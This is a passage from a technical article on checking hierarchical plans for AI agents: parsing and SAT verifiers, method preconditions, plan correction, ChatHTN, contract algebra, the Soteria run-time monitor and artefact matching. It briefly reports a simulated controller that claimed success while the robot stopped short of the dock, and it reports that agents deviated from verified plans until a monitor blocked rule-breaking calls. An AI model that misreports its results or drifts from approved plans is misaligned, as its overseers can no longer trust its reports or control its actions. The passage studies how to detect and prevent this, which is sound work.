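
The cells for single steps contain the steps themselves, and the cell for step 5 also contains "Write the answer". The remaining ten cells look like this for the valid plan and for the faulty plan in which step 5 comes before step 4:

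| Positions in the plan | Valid plan: 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Wrong order: 1, 2, 3, 5, 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Collect the figures | Collect the figures |
| 2–3 | empty | empty |
| 3–4 | Work out each rise | empty |
| 4–5 | empty | empty |
| 1–3 | empty | empty |
| 2–4 | empty | empty |
| 3–5 | Finish | empty |
| 1–4 | empty | empty |
| 2–5 | empty | empty |
| 1–5 | Compare the shops | empty |

In the valid plan, positions 3 and 4 form "Work out each rise". Adding position 5 gives "Finish", and joining that to "Collect the figures" gives the whole task, "Compare the shops", in the last cell. The task can therefore produce the whole plan, and the cuts that led there make up the plan tree. In the faulty plan, position 4 holds step 5. No rule joins step 3 to step 5, or step 5 to step 4, so nothing longer than "Collect the figures" forms. The last cell stays empty, and the verifier rejects the plan.

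The table for five steps requires 20 cuts, and a plan of $n$ steps requires $n(n^2-1)/6$, or 166,650 for a hundred steps. The work at each cut depends on the number of rules. The verifier tests executability separately by going through the steps in order, which is easier. The faulty plan also fails this test, because step 5 needs `south_rise` before step 4 has written it.

CYK works only if each task produces an unbroken stretch of steps. If the methods allowed "Collect the figures" and "Work out each rise" to overlap, an agent could finish North before starting South, taking the steps in the order 1, 3, 2, 4, 5. The steps of "Collect the figures" would then be at positions 1 and 3, and no single cell would correspond to them. Parsing-based verifiers for partially ordered plans exist, but they must track scattered sets of steps, and there can be exponentially many such sets.

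### Translating the problem for other solvers

Another approach is to translate verification into a problem that fast general-purpose programs can already handle. In *This Is a Solution! (. . . but Is It though?)*, Behnke, Höller and Biundo (2017) built what they describe as the first HTN plan verifier by translating verification into propositional satisfiability (SAT). SAT asks whether a formula's variables can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true.

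The formula describes a plan tree in layers. Layer 0 contains the initial task, and each later layer contains what the previous one becomes when every compound task is split and every step is copied down. For the two shops, layer 1 contains the three subtasks and layer 2 the five steps. The variables record which task is at each position in each layer, which method splits it, which tasks in the next layer are its children, and which tasks come before which. The formula requires that:

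- each position holds at most one task;
- each compound task uses exactly one method and has the children that the method requires;
- every task below layer 0 has a parent;
- children inherit their parents' order;
- the last layer matches the plan.

If a SAT solver finds values that satisfy the formula, the verifier can read the plan tree from them. The solver would find none for the wrong order, which puts step 5 before step 4. Step 4 must come before step 5 in layer 2 because "Work out each rise" comes before "Write the answer" in layer 1.

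If the formula has no solution, that only rules out trees with up to the chosen number of layers. That number must therefore be certain to be large enough, but the formula grows with it. Behnke and colleagues found bounds up to 1,000 times smaller than their earlier ones. A simple encoding of "at most one" would still have produced as many as 442 trillion clauses, the small conditions that make up the formula. A more compact encoding brought the largest formula down to 390 million. The verifier then accepted every valid plan in the experiments and rejected the invalid ones. Most checks took less than 100 seconds, and the longest took 1,123.

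Höller and colleagues (2022) instead turn verification into a planning problem. They alter the original problem so that the plan under test is the only one a planner could find. Extra facts $f_0, f_1, \dots, f_n$ act as a counter. For the step at position $i$, they make a copy that requires $f_{i-1}$, removes it and adds $f_i$. All other steps get a precondition that can never be true, and the goal includes $f_n$. They then replace each ordinary step in a method with a compound task that can become any of that step's copies. An ordinary HTN planner can solve the altered problem only if the original methods produce the plan.

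If the plan swaps steps 4 and 5, step 5 gets the counter value that allows it to run fourth, and step 4 can only run fifth. The methods still require step 4 to run before step 5, so the altered problem has no solution.

To compare the approaches, the researchers collected plans from planners that had competed in 2020, including invalid plans from early, buggy versions of those planners. The table gives the share of plans each verifier decided within ten minutes and 8 GB of memory per plan. The planning approach appears twice, once with a planner that searches forward from the initial state and once with a SAT-based planner.

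| Plans | Number | Planning, forward search | Planning, SAT-based | Parsing | 2017 SAT verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order, valid | 10,961 | 99.3% | 89.0% | 83.6% | – |
| Fixed order, invalid | 1,406 | 97.0% | 51.7% | 92.5% | – |
| Partial order, valid | 1,211 | 89.8% | 98.9% | – | – |
| Partial order, invalid | 138 | 93.5% | 46.4% | – | – |
| *Without method preconditions:* | | | | | |
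| Fixed order, valid | 11,304 | 85.6% | 79.5% | 69.8% | 9.2% |
| Fixed order, invalid | 1,063 | 84.5% | 38.2% | 86.1% | 64.4% |
| Partial order, valid | 1,243 | 88.7% | 97.5% | 78.3% | 72.2% |
| Partial order, invalid | 106 | 92.5% | 53.8% | 100% | 97.2% |

(A dash means that the verifier did not support the competition's rules for that set.)

The planning approach is the best overall, but no single version of it is best in every case. The SAT-based planner confirms valid partially ordered plans very well but is poor at rejecting invalid ones. Höller and colleagues attribute this to its design, since planning benchmarks rarely include unsolvable problems. The rows for invalid plans matter most to anyone using a verifier to catch mistakes, and parsing does best on both of them in the lower half of the table. The 2017 verifier's 9.2% also shows how much the results depend on the test set, since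 it had handled all the plans in its own experiments.

These figures are a few years old. In 2023, Lin, Behnke and Bercher reported a new SAT translation that outperformed the planning approach on partially ordered problems.

### Conditions that stop being true

The lower half of the table leaves out method preconditions, which are conditions for using a method. For example, a company might allow the method "Get the figures from the shared folder" only if the folder is online. Ignoring these conditions lets many invalid plans pass. When Höller and colleagues removed them from the benchmark, 343 of the 1,406 invalid fixed-order plans became valid, as did 32 of the 138 invalid partially ordered ones.

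It is less obvious when a method precondition has to be true. In HDDL, the language the competition uses for its problems, each method gets an invisible checking step that must come before all its subtasks. If the order is only partial, steps from elsewhere in the plan can run between the check and the first real step and change the state, which a fixed order prevents.

Oates (2026), in *But It Was True When I Checked*, describes a robot that must ship an order and do maintenance on its loading bay. The method for shipping requires an open bay, and maintenance closes the bay and later reopens it. Under the HDDL rule, the robot may check that the bay is open, close it for maintenance, and then ship the order through the closed bay. A verifier that follows the rule accepts this plan.

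The older SHOP2 planner has a stricter rule, which requires the condition to hold immediately before the first step that the method produces. When the example is extended to five steps, the HDDL rule accepts all 30 possible orders, while the SHOP2 rule accepts only 19. Parsing-based verifiers use the SHOP2 rule, and the SAT and planning translations use the HDDL rule, so two correctly working verifiers can disagree about the same plan.

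HDDL's designers chose the weaker rule partly because they saw no easy way to express the stricter one in a standard HTN problem. Oates found a way that needs only two extra facts, which work like a lock. The checking step can run only when the lock is open, and running it closes the lock. Then only checks for methods further down the same branch and the first real step of that branch can run, and that first step reopens the lock. Each method marks in advance which subtask will supply the first step. The paper includes a computer-checked proof that this encoding allows exactly the plans that the stricter rule allows.

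Behnke, Höller and Biundo wrote in 2017 that leaving method preconditions out of the formalism was "not a real restriction", because a checking step could replace them. Oates points out that this is true for a fixed order, but that with a partial order the replacement changes which plans count as valid.

Even the stricter rule protects only the first step. The robot may load the order while the bay is open, but maintenance may close the bay before the robot dispatches the order. If a later step also needs the bay to be open, that step must have the same precondition. Agents that work in parallel face the same problem when one chooses a method because a file exists and another then moves the file.

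### From rejecting a plan to correcting it

A verifier can supply the decomposition tree as proof that a plan is valid, but when it rejects a plan, it usually reports only the rejection, which is little help to someone who has to fix the plan. In a talk abstract published by ICAPS (2025), the main conference on automated planning, Roman Barták argues for plan correction, which suggests changes, such as inserting or deleting steps, that would make an invalid plan valid.

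Correction can fix the wrong order in the two-shops plan with two changes, by deleting step 5 from fourth place and inserting it at the end. If the plan contains an extra step that counts each shop's staff, deleting that step is enough. If step 2 shows South's figures on screen without saving a table, correction can replace it with the step the method requires. Unlike a bare rejection, these suggestions also show where the plan went wrong.

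The result depends on which changes are allowed and which task the plan has to accomplish. Barták describes a plan as valid if it can be obtained by decomposing some task. If the steps are in the wrong order, a program that can only delete steps might keep steps 1 and 2 and remove the rest. The remaining steps are a valid plan for "Collect the figures", but they don't include comparing the shops. A checker for agents should therefore hold the top-level task constant while looking for corrections. Even then, the user might not have chosen the smallest change.

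Barták sees the same idea behind several other problems, including repairing a plan after something goes wrong and planning itself, which can be treated as correcting an empty plan by inserting steps. The abstract gives a general argument for this but no measurements.

### Working plans that the methods reject

A verifier can reject a plan that would have worked. In the two-shops example, step 3 needs the table from step 1, step 4 needs the table from step 2, and step 5 needs both rises. Six different orders would work, but the four methods allow only one of them. If the methods left the order open within "Collect the figures" and within "Work out each rise", the verifier would accept four. To accept all six, the top-level method would also have to let those two subtasks overlap and rely on preconditions to ensure that each rise is worked out after its figures are collected, but then fast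 parsing with CYK would no longer be possible.

Once a plan and its tree have passed, removing unneeded ordering constraints adds some flexibility and takes less computation. *Lose the Order, Keep the Hierarchy* (Togarepi, Quenard and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure that keeps every ordering that the methods impose or that the steps' preconditions and effects require, and drops the others. On 71 competition problems, this removed about 10% of the ordering constraints. The procedure can't allow an order that would work but that the methods forbid.

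Whether such a rejection is a mistake depends on what the methods are for. If they only help a planner find a solution quickly, a plan that works without them is fine. But methods can also contain facts about the world that appear nowhere else. Höller and colleagues give the example of a delivery problem in which only the methods track each truck's location. The individual steps have no preconditions about location, so a plan that ignored the methods could unload a truck in a city it had never reached. Similarly, the Minecraft blocks stay supported only because the decompositions place them in the right order. Methods can also include company policy, such as the use of audited figures, which a plan can break without failing.

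As a compromise, task insertion allows a plan to contain extra steps that no method produced, as long as the other steps form a valid decomposition and the whole sequence is executable. Geier and Bercher's *On the Decidability of HTN Planning with Task Insertion* (2011) introduced this version of HTN planning, which suits problems where the methods are incomplete. A paper by Chan, Roberts and Nau in the 2025 ICAPS proceedings uses a related idea for planning under uncertainty. Their planner uses methods where they exist and searches among all possible steps where they don't. In a preliminary test on one hand-made problem domain, adding methods consistently improved the results.

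For the two shops, task insertion would allow an agent to add up a column again as a precaution, or to convert a file that arrived in an unexpected format. But it would also allow the needless staff count and, worse, a step that replaced South's audited figure with one from a draft report, since step 4 needs only a table called `south_sales`. The verifier would catch that replacement only if the state recorded whether the table was audited and step 4 required an audited table.

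Insertion can only add steps, so it does not help an agent that gets both shops' figures from one combined report and leaves steps 1 and 2 out of the plan. It also does not help if step 2 runs before step 1, because the decomposition's steps must still follow an order the methods allow. Insertion doesn't make verification easier either. Behnke and colleagues showed that verification remains NP-complete with insertion, and Lauer and colleagues found the same PSPACE and EXPTIME results for rules with variables.

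### Where the methods come from

Most language-model agents make up their own subtasks, so there are no methods to check their plans against. To verify such a plan, someone would have to name every kind of task in advance, list the acceptable ways of splitting each one, and give every step exact preconditions and effects. This is realistic for repeated procedures such as refunds or monthly accounts, where a company may already have a written process, but not for open-ended requests.

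A language model can also write the methods, as some recent work proposes. That makes verification possible in more places, but if the same model wrote the methods and the plan, it may have made the same mistake in both, and the plan would pass despite the mistake.

Rules written by people can also be wrong. Georgievski and Aiello recount that the 2000 planning competition disqualified SHOP, SHOP2's predecessor, because its faulty hand-written rules produced plans that did not solve the problems. Checking those plans against the same rules would not have revealed the error. In the two-shops example, whoever writes the methods might forget that North reports in euros and leave the conversion out of "Work out each rise". Every plan that followed this method would pass the check and result in a reported tie.

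A verifier therefore tests coverage only against the methods. It can confirm that a plan splits "Work out each rise" in a permitted way, but not that the permitted way produces two comparable amounts. Checking that requires a separate description of the compound task, which the method must meet. Some versions of HTN planning provide one by attaching preconditions and effects to compound tasks. *More than a Name?*, by Bercher, Höller and colleagues, explains that these can help people who write methods ensure that the methods do what the task is meant to do.

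## Checking that the subtasks achieve the parent task

A plan can follow its methods and still fail to achieve the parent task, because compound tasks in a standard HTN have no preconditions or effects of their own, as Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo note in *ChatHTN* (2025). A contract adds them by stating what must be true when a task starts and what must be true when it ends.

### Three conditions

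Suppose a parent task has precondition $P$ and effect $E$, and a planner splits it into subtasks $t_1, \dots, t_n$ that run in that order. Each subtask $t_i$ has its own precondition $P_i$ and effect $E_i$. Let $\Sigma_0 = P$ be what the checker knows at the start. After each subtask, its knowledge $\Sigma_i$ consists of $E_i$ and whatever in $\Sigma_{i-1}$ the subtask leaves unchanged. The subtasks meet the parent's contract if

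$$P \Rightarrow P_1, \qquad \Sigma_i \Rightarrow P_{i+1} \ \text{ for } 1 \le i < n, \qquad \Sigma_n \Rightarrow E$$

The parent task's precondition must be enough for the first subtask to start, the state after each subtask must be enough for the next one to start, and the final state must include everything the parent task is supposed to achieve.

The checker has to carry facts forward because a subtask often relies on something made much earlier. In the two-shops plan, step 2 writes the table `south_sales`, step 3 runs next, and step 4 reads the table. The checker can assume the table is still there only if the contract for step 3 lists everything that step may change.

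In the missing-year example, "Collect the figures" could have the precondition that both shops' audited accounts are available and the effect that `north_sales` and `south_sales` each contain audited sales for both years.

| Point in the plan | Sound plan | Step 1 gets only North's second year |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Both accounts available | Both accounts available |
| After step 1 | `north_sales` has years 1 and 2 | `north_sales` has year 2 |
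| After step 2 | `south_sales` also has years 1 and 2 | `south_sales` has years 1 and 2, `north_sales` still only year 2 |
| Parent's effect | True | False, because North's year 1 is missing |

Both steps can start in either plan, since they require only the accounts. The faulty plan fails the last condition. The checker reports the failure before any step runs and identifies "Collect the figures" as the place to look.

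A vaguer contract for "Collect the figures" might guarantee only that the two tables exist. The faulty plan would then pass at this level but fail one level up, because "Work out each rise" needs both years and a table can exist without them. If the precondition of "Work out each rise" were equally vague, the plan would fail when the checker compared it with the precondition of step 3, which it would not imply. The sound plan would fail in the same way, so vague contracts in the middle of the tree cause false alarms, but they do not let the fault through. The fault gets through if the contract for step 3 is vague too, or if the contract for step 1 wrongly guarantees both years.

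### Verifier tasks in ChatHTN

ChatHTN is an HTN planner that queries ChatGPT for a decomposition when none of its own methods leads to a plan. ChatGPT receives the task, its preconditions and effects, the current state and the available actions, and returns a sequence of steps. The planner then continues as usual.

ChatHTN puts a verifier task after every decomposition to keep bad suggestions out of the finished plan. This task changes nothing, and its preconditions are the parent task's effects. In the two-shops plan, the verifier for "Collect the figures" would come right after step 2 and require both tables to contain both years.

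The planner works through its task list in order and updates the state after each step. It treats a verifier like any other step, so it can continue only if the verifier's preconditions are true, which means that the subtasks have achieved the parent's effects. If they have not, the planner discards that decomposition and tries another. The same argument applies to each remaining task on the list, so a finished plan achieves all of them in turn. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues call this soundness, and it holds no matter how poor ChatGPT's suggestions are.

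ChatHTN was originally expected to need verifiers only for decompositions that a program had produced. Its hand-written methods gave correct plans when used alone, but combining them with ChatGPT's decompositions sometimes gave plans that did not achieve the task. ChatHTN therefore checks the hand-written methods as well.

The researchers tested ChatHTN with gpt-4-turbo on one problem in each of three domains: delivering packages, cleaning and tidying a house, and searching for survivors with a drone. With all methods available, it never called ChatGPT. They then removed methods, one at a time or all those for one task, and allowed up to five attempts. ChatHTN found a plan in every case, usually on the first attempt, although one package-delivery case took all five. When they made the problems unsolvable, ChatGPT still suggested steps, but ChatHTN correctly returned no plan.

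Soundness depends on the declared effects, not on these tests, which are small. If the effect of "Collect the figures" omitted "audited", the verifier would accept a draft figure. A verifier also checks the state only when its task ends, so a later task could delete `north_sales` without failing that check. The state is simulated, so if an action's description is wrong, the plan can pass every verifier and still fail in the real world. ChatHTN is also not complete, which means it can miss a plan that exists.

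Decomposing goals instead of tasks gives similar protection without extra steps. In the planner that Chan, Roberts and Nau describe in the 2025 ICAPS proceedings, the last subgoal of every method must be the method's own goal. The planner removes a goal from its list only when that goal is true in the current state, so it cannot mark a parent goal complete while that goal is still false.

### Approving the upper level first

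ChatHTN expands every task and simulates every step. Approving the upper level of a large plan before working out the details would be convenient but unreliable, because an upper-level plan can look sound even when no workable detailed plan exists for it.

In 1991, Bacchus and Yang described the ideal case, which they called the downward refinement property. If a problem has a solution, every upper-level plan that solves it can be refined into a working lower-level plan. A planner then never has to go back and choose a different upper-level plan. The two-shops problem would lack this property if the upper level offered a choice between the audited accounts and a combined report that does not exist, because both choices would look equally good at that level but only one could be carried out.

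Staud's paper in the ICAPS proceedings describes a related class of domains, in which a task whose preconditions are true always has a working decomposition. To recognise these domains, he tests whether each precondition of a subtask is either a precondition of the parent or something that other subtasks of the same parent can establish. The test must also require that no subtask makes such a fact false before a later subtask needs it. Otherwise, a maintenance subtask could close a loading bay that was open when the parent task began.

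His example, a program that plans a small city, shows how easily the guarantee is lost. If every plot is free, the planner can always build the next quarter, but one blocked plot can make a residential quarter impossible. If homes also need electricity, success depends on whether the planner put a power plant in an earlier quarter, so it may have to revise that choice.

Whether earlier choices matter greatly affects how much a planner has to search. Suppose a parent has five subtasks with three alternatives each, and working out one subtask in detail means examining 1,000 states. By Staud's worst-case formulas, his planner examines 15,000 states if revising one subtask never helps another, and 1,215,000 if it can. An ordinary HTN planner that searches all the details together examines $1{,}000^5$, or a million billion. Staud notes that making the power supply visible as a precondition at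 the upper level can remove the dependence between quarters. The planner then has to track more facts at that level, and someone has to know which facts matter.

Marthi, Russell and Wolfe's angelic planning (2008) does not require every upper-level plan to work. It describes each high-level action $h$ by its reachable set $R_h(s)$, which contains every state that some way of carrying out $h$ from state $s$ could lead to. Calculating this set exactly can be as hard as planning, so the planner uses two approximations:

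$$R_h^-(s) \subseteq R_h(s) \subseteq R_h^+(s)$$

The pessimistic set $R_h^-$ contains only states that the action can definitely reach. The optimistic set $R_h^+$ contains every state the action can reach, and possibly some it cannot. The planner passes these sets through the plan, one action after another. If the final pessimistic set contains a goal state, some refinement of the plan will succeed, and the planner can commit to the plan. If the final optimistic set contains no goal state, no refinement will succeed, and the planner can reject the plan without expanding it. Otherwise, it has to examine the plan in more detail. Someone has to describe both sets for every high-level action, and if the optimistic sets are much larger than the pessimistic ones, most plans stay undecided.

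The guarantee is that at least one refinement works, assuming the planner chooses which one to use. This fits delegation poorly, because the subagent may make that choice instead. Suppose "Get South's sales" can end with either an audited table or a draft, and the user needs the audited one. The task's reachable set contains a state that satisfies the user, but the subagent may produce the draft. For a delegated task, every outcome the subagent is free to choose should be acceptable, as a contract requires.

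*Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains* (Banihashemi, Patel and Lespérance, 2025) restates a stricter condition from earlier work by Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance. A refinement mapping links two descriptions of the same domain by assigning each high-level action a small program of low-level actions, and each high-level fact a condition on low-level facts. For example, it could map the action "Collect the figures" to step 1 followed by step 2, and the fact "figures collected" to the condition that both tables contain two audited years.

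The high-level description is a sound abstraction if every possible version of the low level has a matching version of the high level. To match, the two must agree on the facts, a high-level action must be possible exactly when its program can be completed at the low level, and every completed run of the program must end in a state that also matches. If the high-level description can then be used to prove that a plan is executable and reaches its goal, there is certain to be a low-level way of carrying out the plan that also reaches the goal. With a complete abstraction, if the low-level description guarantees that some refinement of a high-level plan will work, this can also be proved from the high-level description.

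Every completed run has to match, so a subagent may choose any way of completing its task. It could still start on an approach that leads to a dead end.

Proving soundness means showing that the preconditions and effects match after every possible sequence of refined actions, not only in the plan at hand. Banihashemi and colleagues describe writing abstractions by hand as laborious and slow, and tested whether GPT-4o could do it. The model made almost no mistakes when it only had to drop details such as a hotel room's view. It made more when it had to merge alternative actions or sequences of actions, and it handled actions better than the facts that go with them. The researchers did not ask GPT-4o for the refinement mapping or prove that its abstractions were sound, so the experiment does not show that a language model can produce an upper level that is safe to rely on.

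### Combining contracts and specifying a missing subtask

The three conditions apply to subtasks that run in a fixed order. *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering* (Damera, Matheu and Baras, 2026) uses a more general form of contract that also covers components running at the same time. A behaviour is a complete record of one run. A contract $C = (A, G)$ consists of the set $A$ of behaviours that satisfy its assumption and the set $G$ of behaviours that satisfy its guarantee. By convention, $G$ includes every behaviour outside $A$, because a task has no requirements to meet when its assumption fails.

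One contract refines another if it assumes no more and promises no less:

$$C_1 \preceq C_2 \quad \text{if and only if} \quad A_1 \supseteq A_2 \ \text{ and } \ G_1 \subseteq G_2$$

Two tasks working together have a composed contract, written $C_1 \otimes C_2$. Its guarantee $G_{12}$ and its assumption $A_{12}$ are

$$G_{12} = G_1 \cap G_2, \qquad A_{12} = \neg G_{12} \cup (A_1 \cap A_2)$$

where $\neg$ means all behaviours outside a set. The pair guarantees what both tasks guarantee. Its assumption has to ensure only that, whenever both guarantees hold, both assumptions hold too. The tasks can therefore supply each other's needs. Step 5 assumes that `north_rise` exists, but the composition of steps 3 and 5 does not have to assume this, because step 3 guarantees it. A decomposition is correct if the composition of all the subtasks' contracts refines the parent's contract.

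The same algebra can specify a subtask that does not exist yet. Let $C = (A, G)$ be the parent's contract and $C_k = (A_k, G_k)$ the composed contract of the subtasks already in place. The quotient

$$C / C_k = \big(A \cap G_k,\ \ (G \cap A_k) \cup \neg(A \cap G_k)\big)$$

is the least demanding contract that completes the decomposition. Any contract for the missing subtask works if it refines the quotient, and no other contract does.

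Suppose a planner has step 4 and needs to write an assignment for step 3. Their parent, "Work out each rise", assumes that both tables are complete and that an exchange rate is available, and guarantees that both rises are correct and in dollars. Step 4 assumes that `south_sales` is complete when it starts, and guarantees a correct `south_rise` in dollars. Under the quotient, step 3 may assume everything the parent assumes, and also that step 4 will meet its contract. Step 3 must then ensure that both rises are correct at the end ($G$) and that `south_sales` is still complete when step 4 starts ($A_k$). Since step 4 provides `south_rise`, step 3 only has to write a correct `north_rise` in dollars and leave `south_sales` intact.

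The requirement to leave `south_sales` intact is easy to forget because it has nothing to do with North. If a subagent cleaned up after step 3 by deleting both tables, `north_rise` would still be correct, but step 4 would be impossible.

Damera and colleagues studied this kind of omission with a simulated warehouse robot. The robot had to reach a dock while staying at least 0.40 m from a worker who crossed its path. Its perception, localization and drive were fixed, and a language model had to supply the controller that steered it. The localization component guarantees an accurate position at rest only if the robot turns no faster than 1.0 radian per second shortly before it stops. A controller that turned at 1.2 radians per second passed every test based on the mission alone and failed every test based on the quotient. In all nine simulated runs, it reported success while the robot stood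 0.26 m from the dock.

They also compared the two requirements on a set of 384 controller designs. Twelve designs met the quotient-based requirement, and all of them were safe even when the other components performed only as well as their contracts required. Of the 112 designs that met the mission-only requirement, 88 were unsafe under those conditions. However, the stricter quotient-based requirement also ruled out at least 12 of the 24 safe designs that met the mission-only requirement.

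The 27-billion-parameter language model never wrote an acceptable controller of its own and only picked designs from the menu. It also picked a safe design when given a plain-language task that listed the other components' limits, so for a small system, a careful written brief may work as well as the quotient. The quotient's advantage is that it automatically includes every neighbour's assumptions and changes when a neighbour's contract changes.

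A quotient can also require something that no component could do, because the algebra doesn't account for what each component can observe. For example, the quotient still requires an answer in dollars even if step 3 never receives the exchange rate. The robot's controller gets the worker's distance only from reports that can be 0.4 seconds old. The researchers had to replace the quotient with a stricter requirement that uses only the information available to the controller, and then check that this requirement refines the quotient.

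### Verifying each sub-plan once

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai et al., 2026) applies contracts to language-model agents that make tool calls, such as an airline agent that cancels bookings. Soteria has a library of sub-plans for standard procedures. It verifies each sub-plan separately, and a parent plan can then call that sub-plan like a tool. When Soteria verifies the parent, it checks that the sub-plan's precondition holds at the point of the call and assumes the postcondition holds afterwards, without examining the sub-plan's steps.

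For a request to cancel a reservation and refund the money, the language model only has to write the top-level plan that connects the cancellation and refund sub-plans. The cancellation contract requires a valid reservation number and guarantees that the reservation is either cancelled or, if the rules forbid this, unchanged. The top-level plan has to handle both outcomes.

A plan in Soteria is a graph of states. Each arrow leaving a state stands for at most one action, such as a tool call, and may carry a condition that decides when the agent takes it. A program verifier called Dafny tracks what must be true in each state, as $\Sigma_i$ does above, but along every branch. It then checks three things:

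- every tool call satisfies the tool's precondition;
- the plan has no unreachable states and cannot get stuck;
- every path obeys the policy rules, such as checking that no flight has been flown before cancelling.

If a check fails, the model receives the error and can revise the plan up to eight times. In one example, a cancellation plan looks up the reservation, checks that it is less than a day old and cancels it. Dafny rejects this plan because no path checks whether any of the flights have already been flown.

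A drawback of hiding the inside of sub-plans is that the parent can check a rule linking calls in different sub-plans only if the contracts include the relevant facts. For example, the rule "Refund the amount shown in the reservation" links two sub-plans if one looks up the reservation and the other pays the refund.

The sub-plans made plans much more likely to pass verification. He and colleagues compared planning with and without them on 50 airline tasks, using GPT-5.4-mini. With sub-plans, 65 of 68 plans passed within the allowed attempts, compared with 38 of 60 when the model had to write one large plan. About 49% passed at the first attempt with sub-plans, compared with 23% without them. The remaining failures were also easier to fix, since most were errors in the code, whereas without sub-plans the model kept breaking policy rules and had to redesign the plan.

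Static verification had less effect on what the agents did. The next table shows results on the same airline tasks as parts of Soteria are added one at a time. A success is a task completed without breaking a rule, and a clean run is one in which the agent breaks no rule, whether or not it completes the task.

| Configuration | GPT-5.4-mini: successes | Clean runs | Gemini 3 Flash: successes | Clean runs |
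|---|---|---|---|---|
| One large plan, not verified | 44% | 74% | 32% | 54% |
| With verification | 46% | 80% | 32% | 56% |
| With sub-plans too | 50% | 80% | 38% | 58% |
| With a run-time monitor too | 60% | 100% | 62% | 100% |

The two percentage points that GPT-5.4-mini gained from verification amount to one of the 50 tasks. Most of the improvement came from the monitor, which blocks tool calls that break a rule. A verified plan offers protection only if the agent follows it, and Soteria's agents were free to deviate.

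The researchers tested the full system on 207 tasks from three benchmarks with four models and found no violations. The monitor enforces the same rules that they used for scoring, so the success rates are better evidence of a benefit. Soteria beat the best of four alternatives with every model on every benchmark, by between 4.7 and 43.9 percentage points. The largest gain was on the retail tasks with Claude Opus 4.6, which succeeded at 90.4% with Soteria and 46.5% with the best alternative. Some of the gains may be fragile. In five repeated runs of the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini and only three revisions per plan, Soteria averaged 50.8% and a rule-based monitor called AgentSpec averaged 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals.

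### When the contracts are wrong

Contracts are hard to write, and a proof based on a wrong contract can give false confidence. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, calls specification the bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations from plain language into PDDL had the right meaning. Many wrong translations are well-formed, so a program that checks only the syntax will accept them. The survey rates the evidence for most of its main findings as very uncertain, and these percentages may not apply to newer models or simpler rules.

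Human review helps but does not remove the problem. For Soteria, a language model drafted the contracts and rules, and the researchers checked them against the policy clause by clause. This took a few hours per benchmark and produced sets of 24, 33 and 41 rules. The researchers still found wrong and missing rules when they later audited the results. In the robot study, test runs led the researchers to change four of the contracts' limits and repair one component before they evaluated any controller.

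Reviewers should first check the root contract against the user's request and the tool contracts against the tools, because the checks between levels of the plan tree cannot show that the root's effect omits the word "audited" or that a tool does not do what its contract specifies. A contract in the middle of the tree needs less scrutiny. It has to follow from the contracts below it, and the levels above can use only what it guarantees. If it is wrong, some check will usually fail, or the mistake will not affect what the root guarantees. Soteria also tests the tool contracts during execution and stops the run if a result violates one.

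Writing exact contracts makes most sense for procedures that an agent repeats, such as cancellations, because the same contracts apply to every customer. For a single research question, writing them for every subtask could take longer than doing the work. A planner could still write down the effects of the few top-level tasks, where a missing subtask does the most damage.

The plans verified this way so far are small. In the airline comparison, the median plan had 8 states with sub-plans and 11 without, and Soteria rejects any plan that contains a loop. ChatHTN's tests used one problem per domain, and Muñoz-Avila and colleagues leave hierarchies with dozens of levels to future work. The robot study derived the requirement for one missing component alongside three fixed ones. Contracts should make larger trees manageable, since each check involves only one parent and its subtasks, but none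 of these studies tested this on a plan with hundreds of steps.

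## Matching inputs, outputs and intermediate artefacts

Exact contracts take a lot of writing. A simpler check needs only a list of the artefacts each task reads and writes. It can find missing files, steps in the wrong order and mismatched formats before the agent runs anything, but it can't show that the subtasks achieve the parent task.

### The matching procedure

The planner lists the inputs and outputs of every task in the plan tree, including the parent tasks. For the two shops, the upper levels look like this:

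| Task | Inputs | Outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the shops (root) | Both shops' audited accounts, exchange rate | The answer |
| Collect the figures | Both shops' audited accounts | `north_sales`, `south_sales` |
| Work out each rise | `north_sales`, `south_sales`, exchange rate | `north_rise`, `south_rise` |
| Write the answer | `north_rise`, `south_rise` | The answer |

The checker then goes through the parent tasks one at a time. For each parent, it keeps a table of available artefacts:

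1. Put the parent's inputs in the table.
2. Take the subtasks in order. Look up each input of the subtask, report any that the table lacks, and then add the subtask's outputs to the table.
3. After the last subtask, report any output that the parent promises but no subtask produces.
4. Report any output that no later subtask reads and the parent does not promise.

If an input is not in the table, the checker searches the later subtasks for one that writes it. If it finds one, the subtasks are in the wrong order. Otherwise, the plan has no source for that input.

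Suppose step 2 shows South's figures on screen but saves no table. The root check passes because all three subtasks get what they need as long as each one produces its declared outputs. At "Collect the figures", the checker's table starts with both accounts. Step 1 adds `north_sales`, and step 2 adds nothing. The parent lists `south_sales` as an output, so the checker reports it as missing. At "Work out each rise", step 4 passes because `south_sales` is among its parent's inputs.

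The checker therefore makes one report, which identifies the faulty decomposition. A checker that looked only at the five steps would report step 4, which is where the run would stop but not where the plan needs fixing. Listing the parents' inputs and outputs also makes the check local. If the planner later splits "Collect the figures" differently but keeps the same inputs and outputs, only that decomposition needs a new check.

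The checker should only warn about an output that no step reads, since it may be a deliberate safeguard such as a backup copy. The warning can also help explain a missing input. If step 2 saves its table as `south_figures` but a later step expects `south_sales`, the checker reports an unread `south_figures` and a missing `south_sales`, which together suggest a naming mistake.

Some planners give only the dependencies between subtasks and leave the order open. The checker then has to find an order by repeatedly choosing a subtask whose inputs are all available. If it gets stuck even though every missing input has a subtask that writes it, the plan contains a cycle. For example, step 3, which writes `north_rise`, might need `south_rise` first so that it can round to the same number of digits, while step 4, which writes `south_rise`, needs `north_rise` for the same reason, so neither step can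 start.

### Branches and joins

*Natural-Language Workflows Are Not Software Yet* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes ARTIC, a compiler that can handle plans whose path depends on what the agent finds. A language model turns a written procedure, such as a clinic's referral rules, into a workflow in which each step declares the artefacts it reads and writes. A conventional program then checks that each artefact is available at every step that reads it.

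A join is a point that the agent can reach by more than one path. ARTIC requires all the paths to provide the artefacts read there, in compatible forms. Let $\mathrm{Pred}(\ell)$ be the set of paths that lead to point $\ell$, and $\mathrm{Reads}(\ell)$ the artefacts that the workflow reads at that point. Then for any two paths $p_1$ and $p_2$ in $\mathrm{Pred}(\ell)$,

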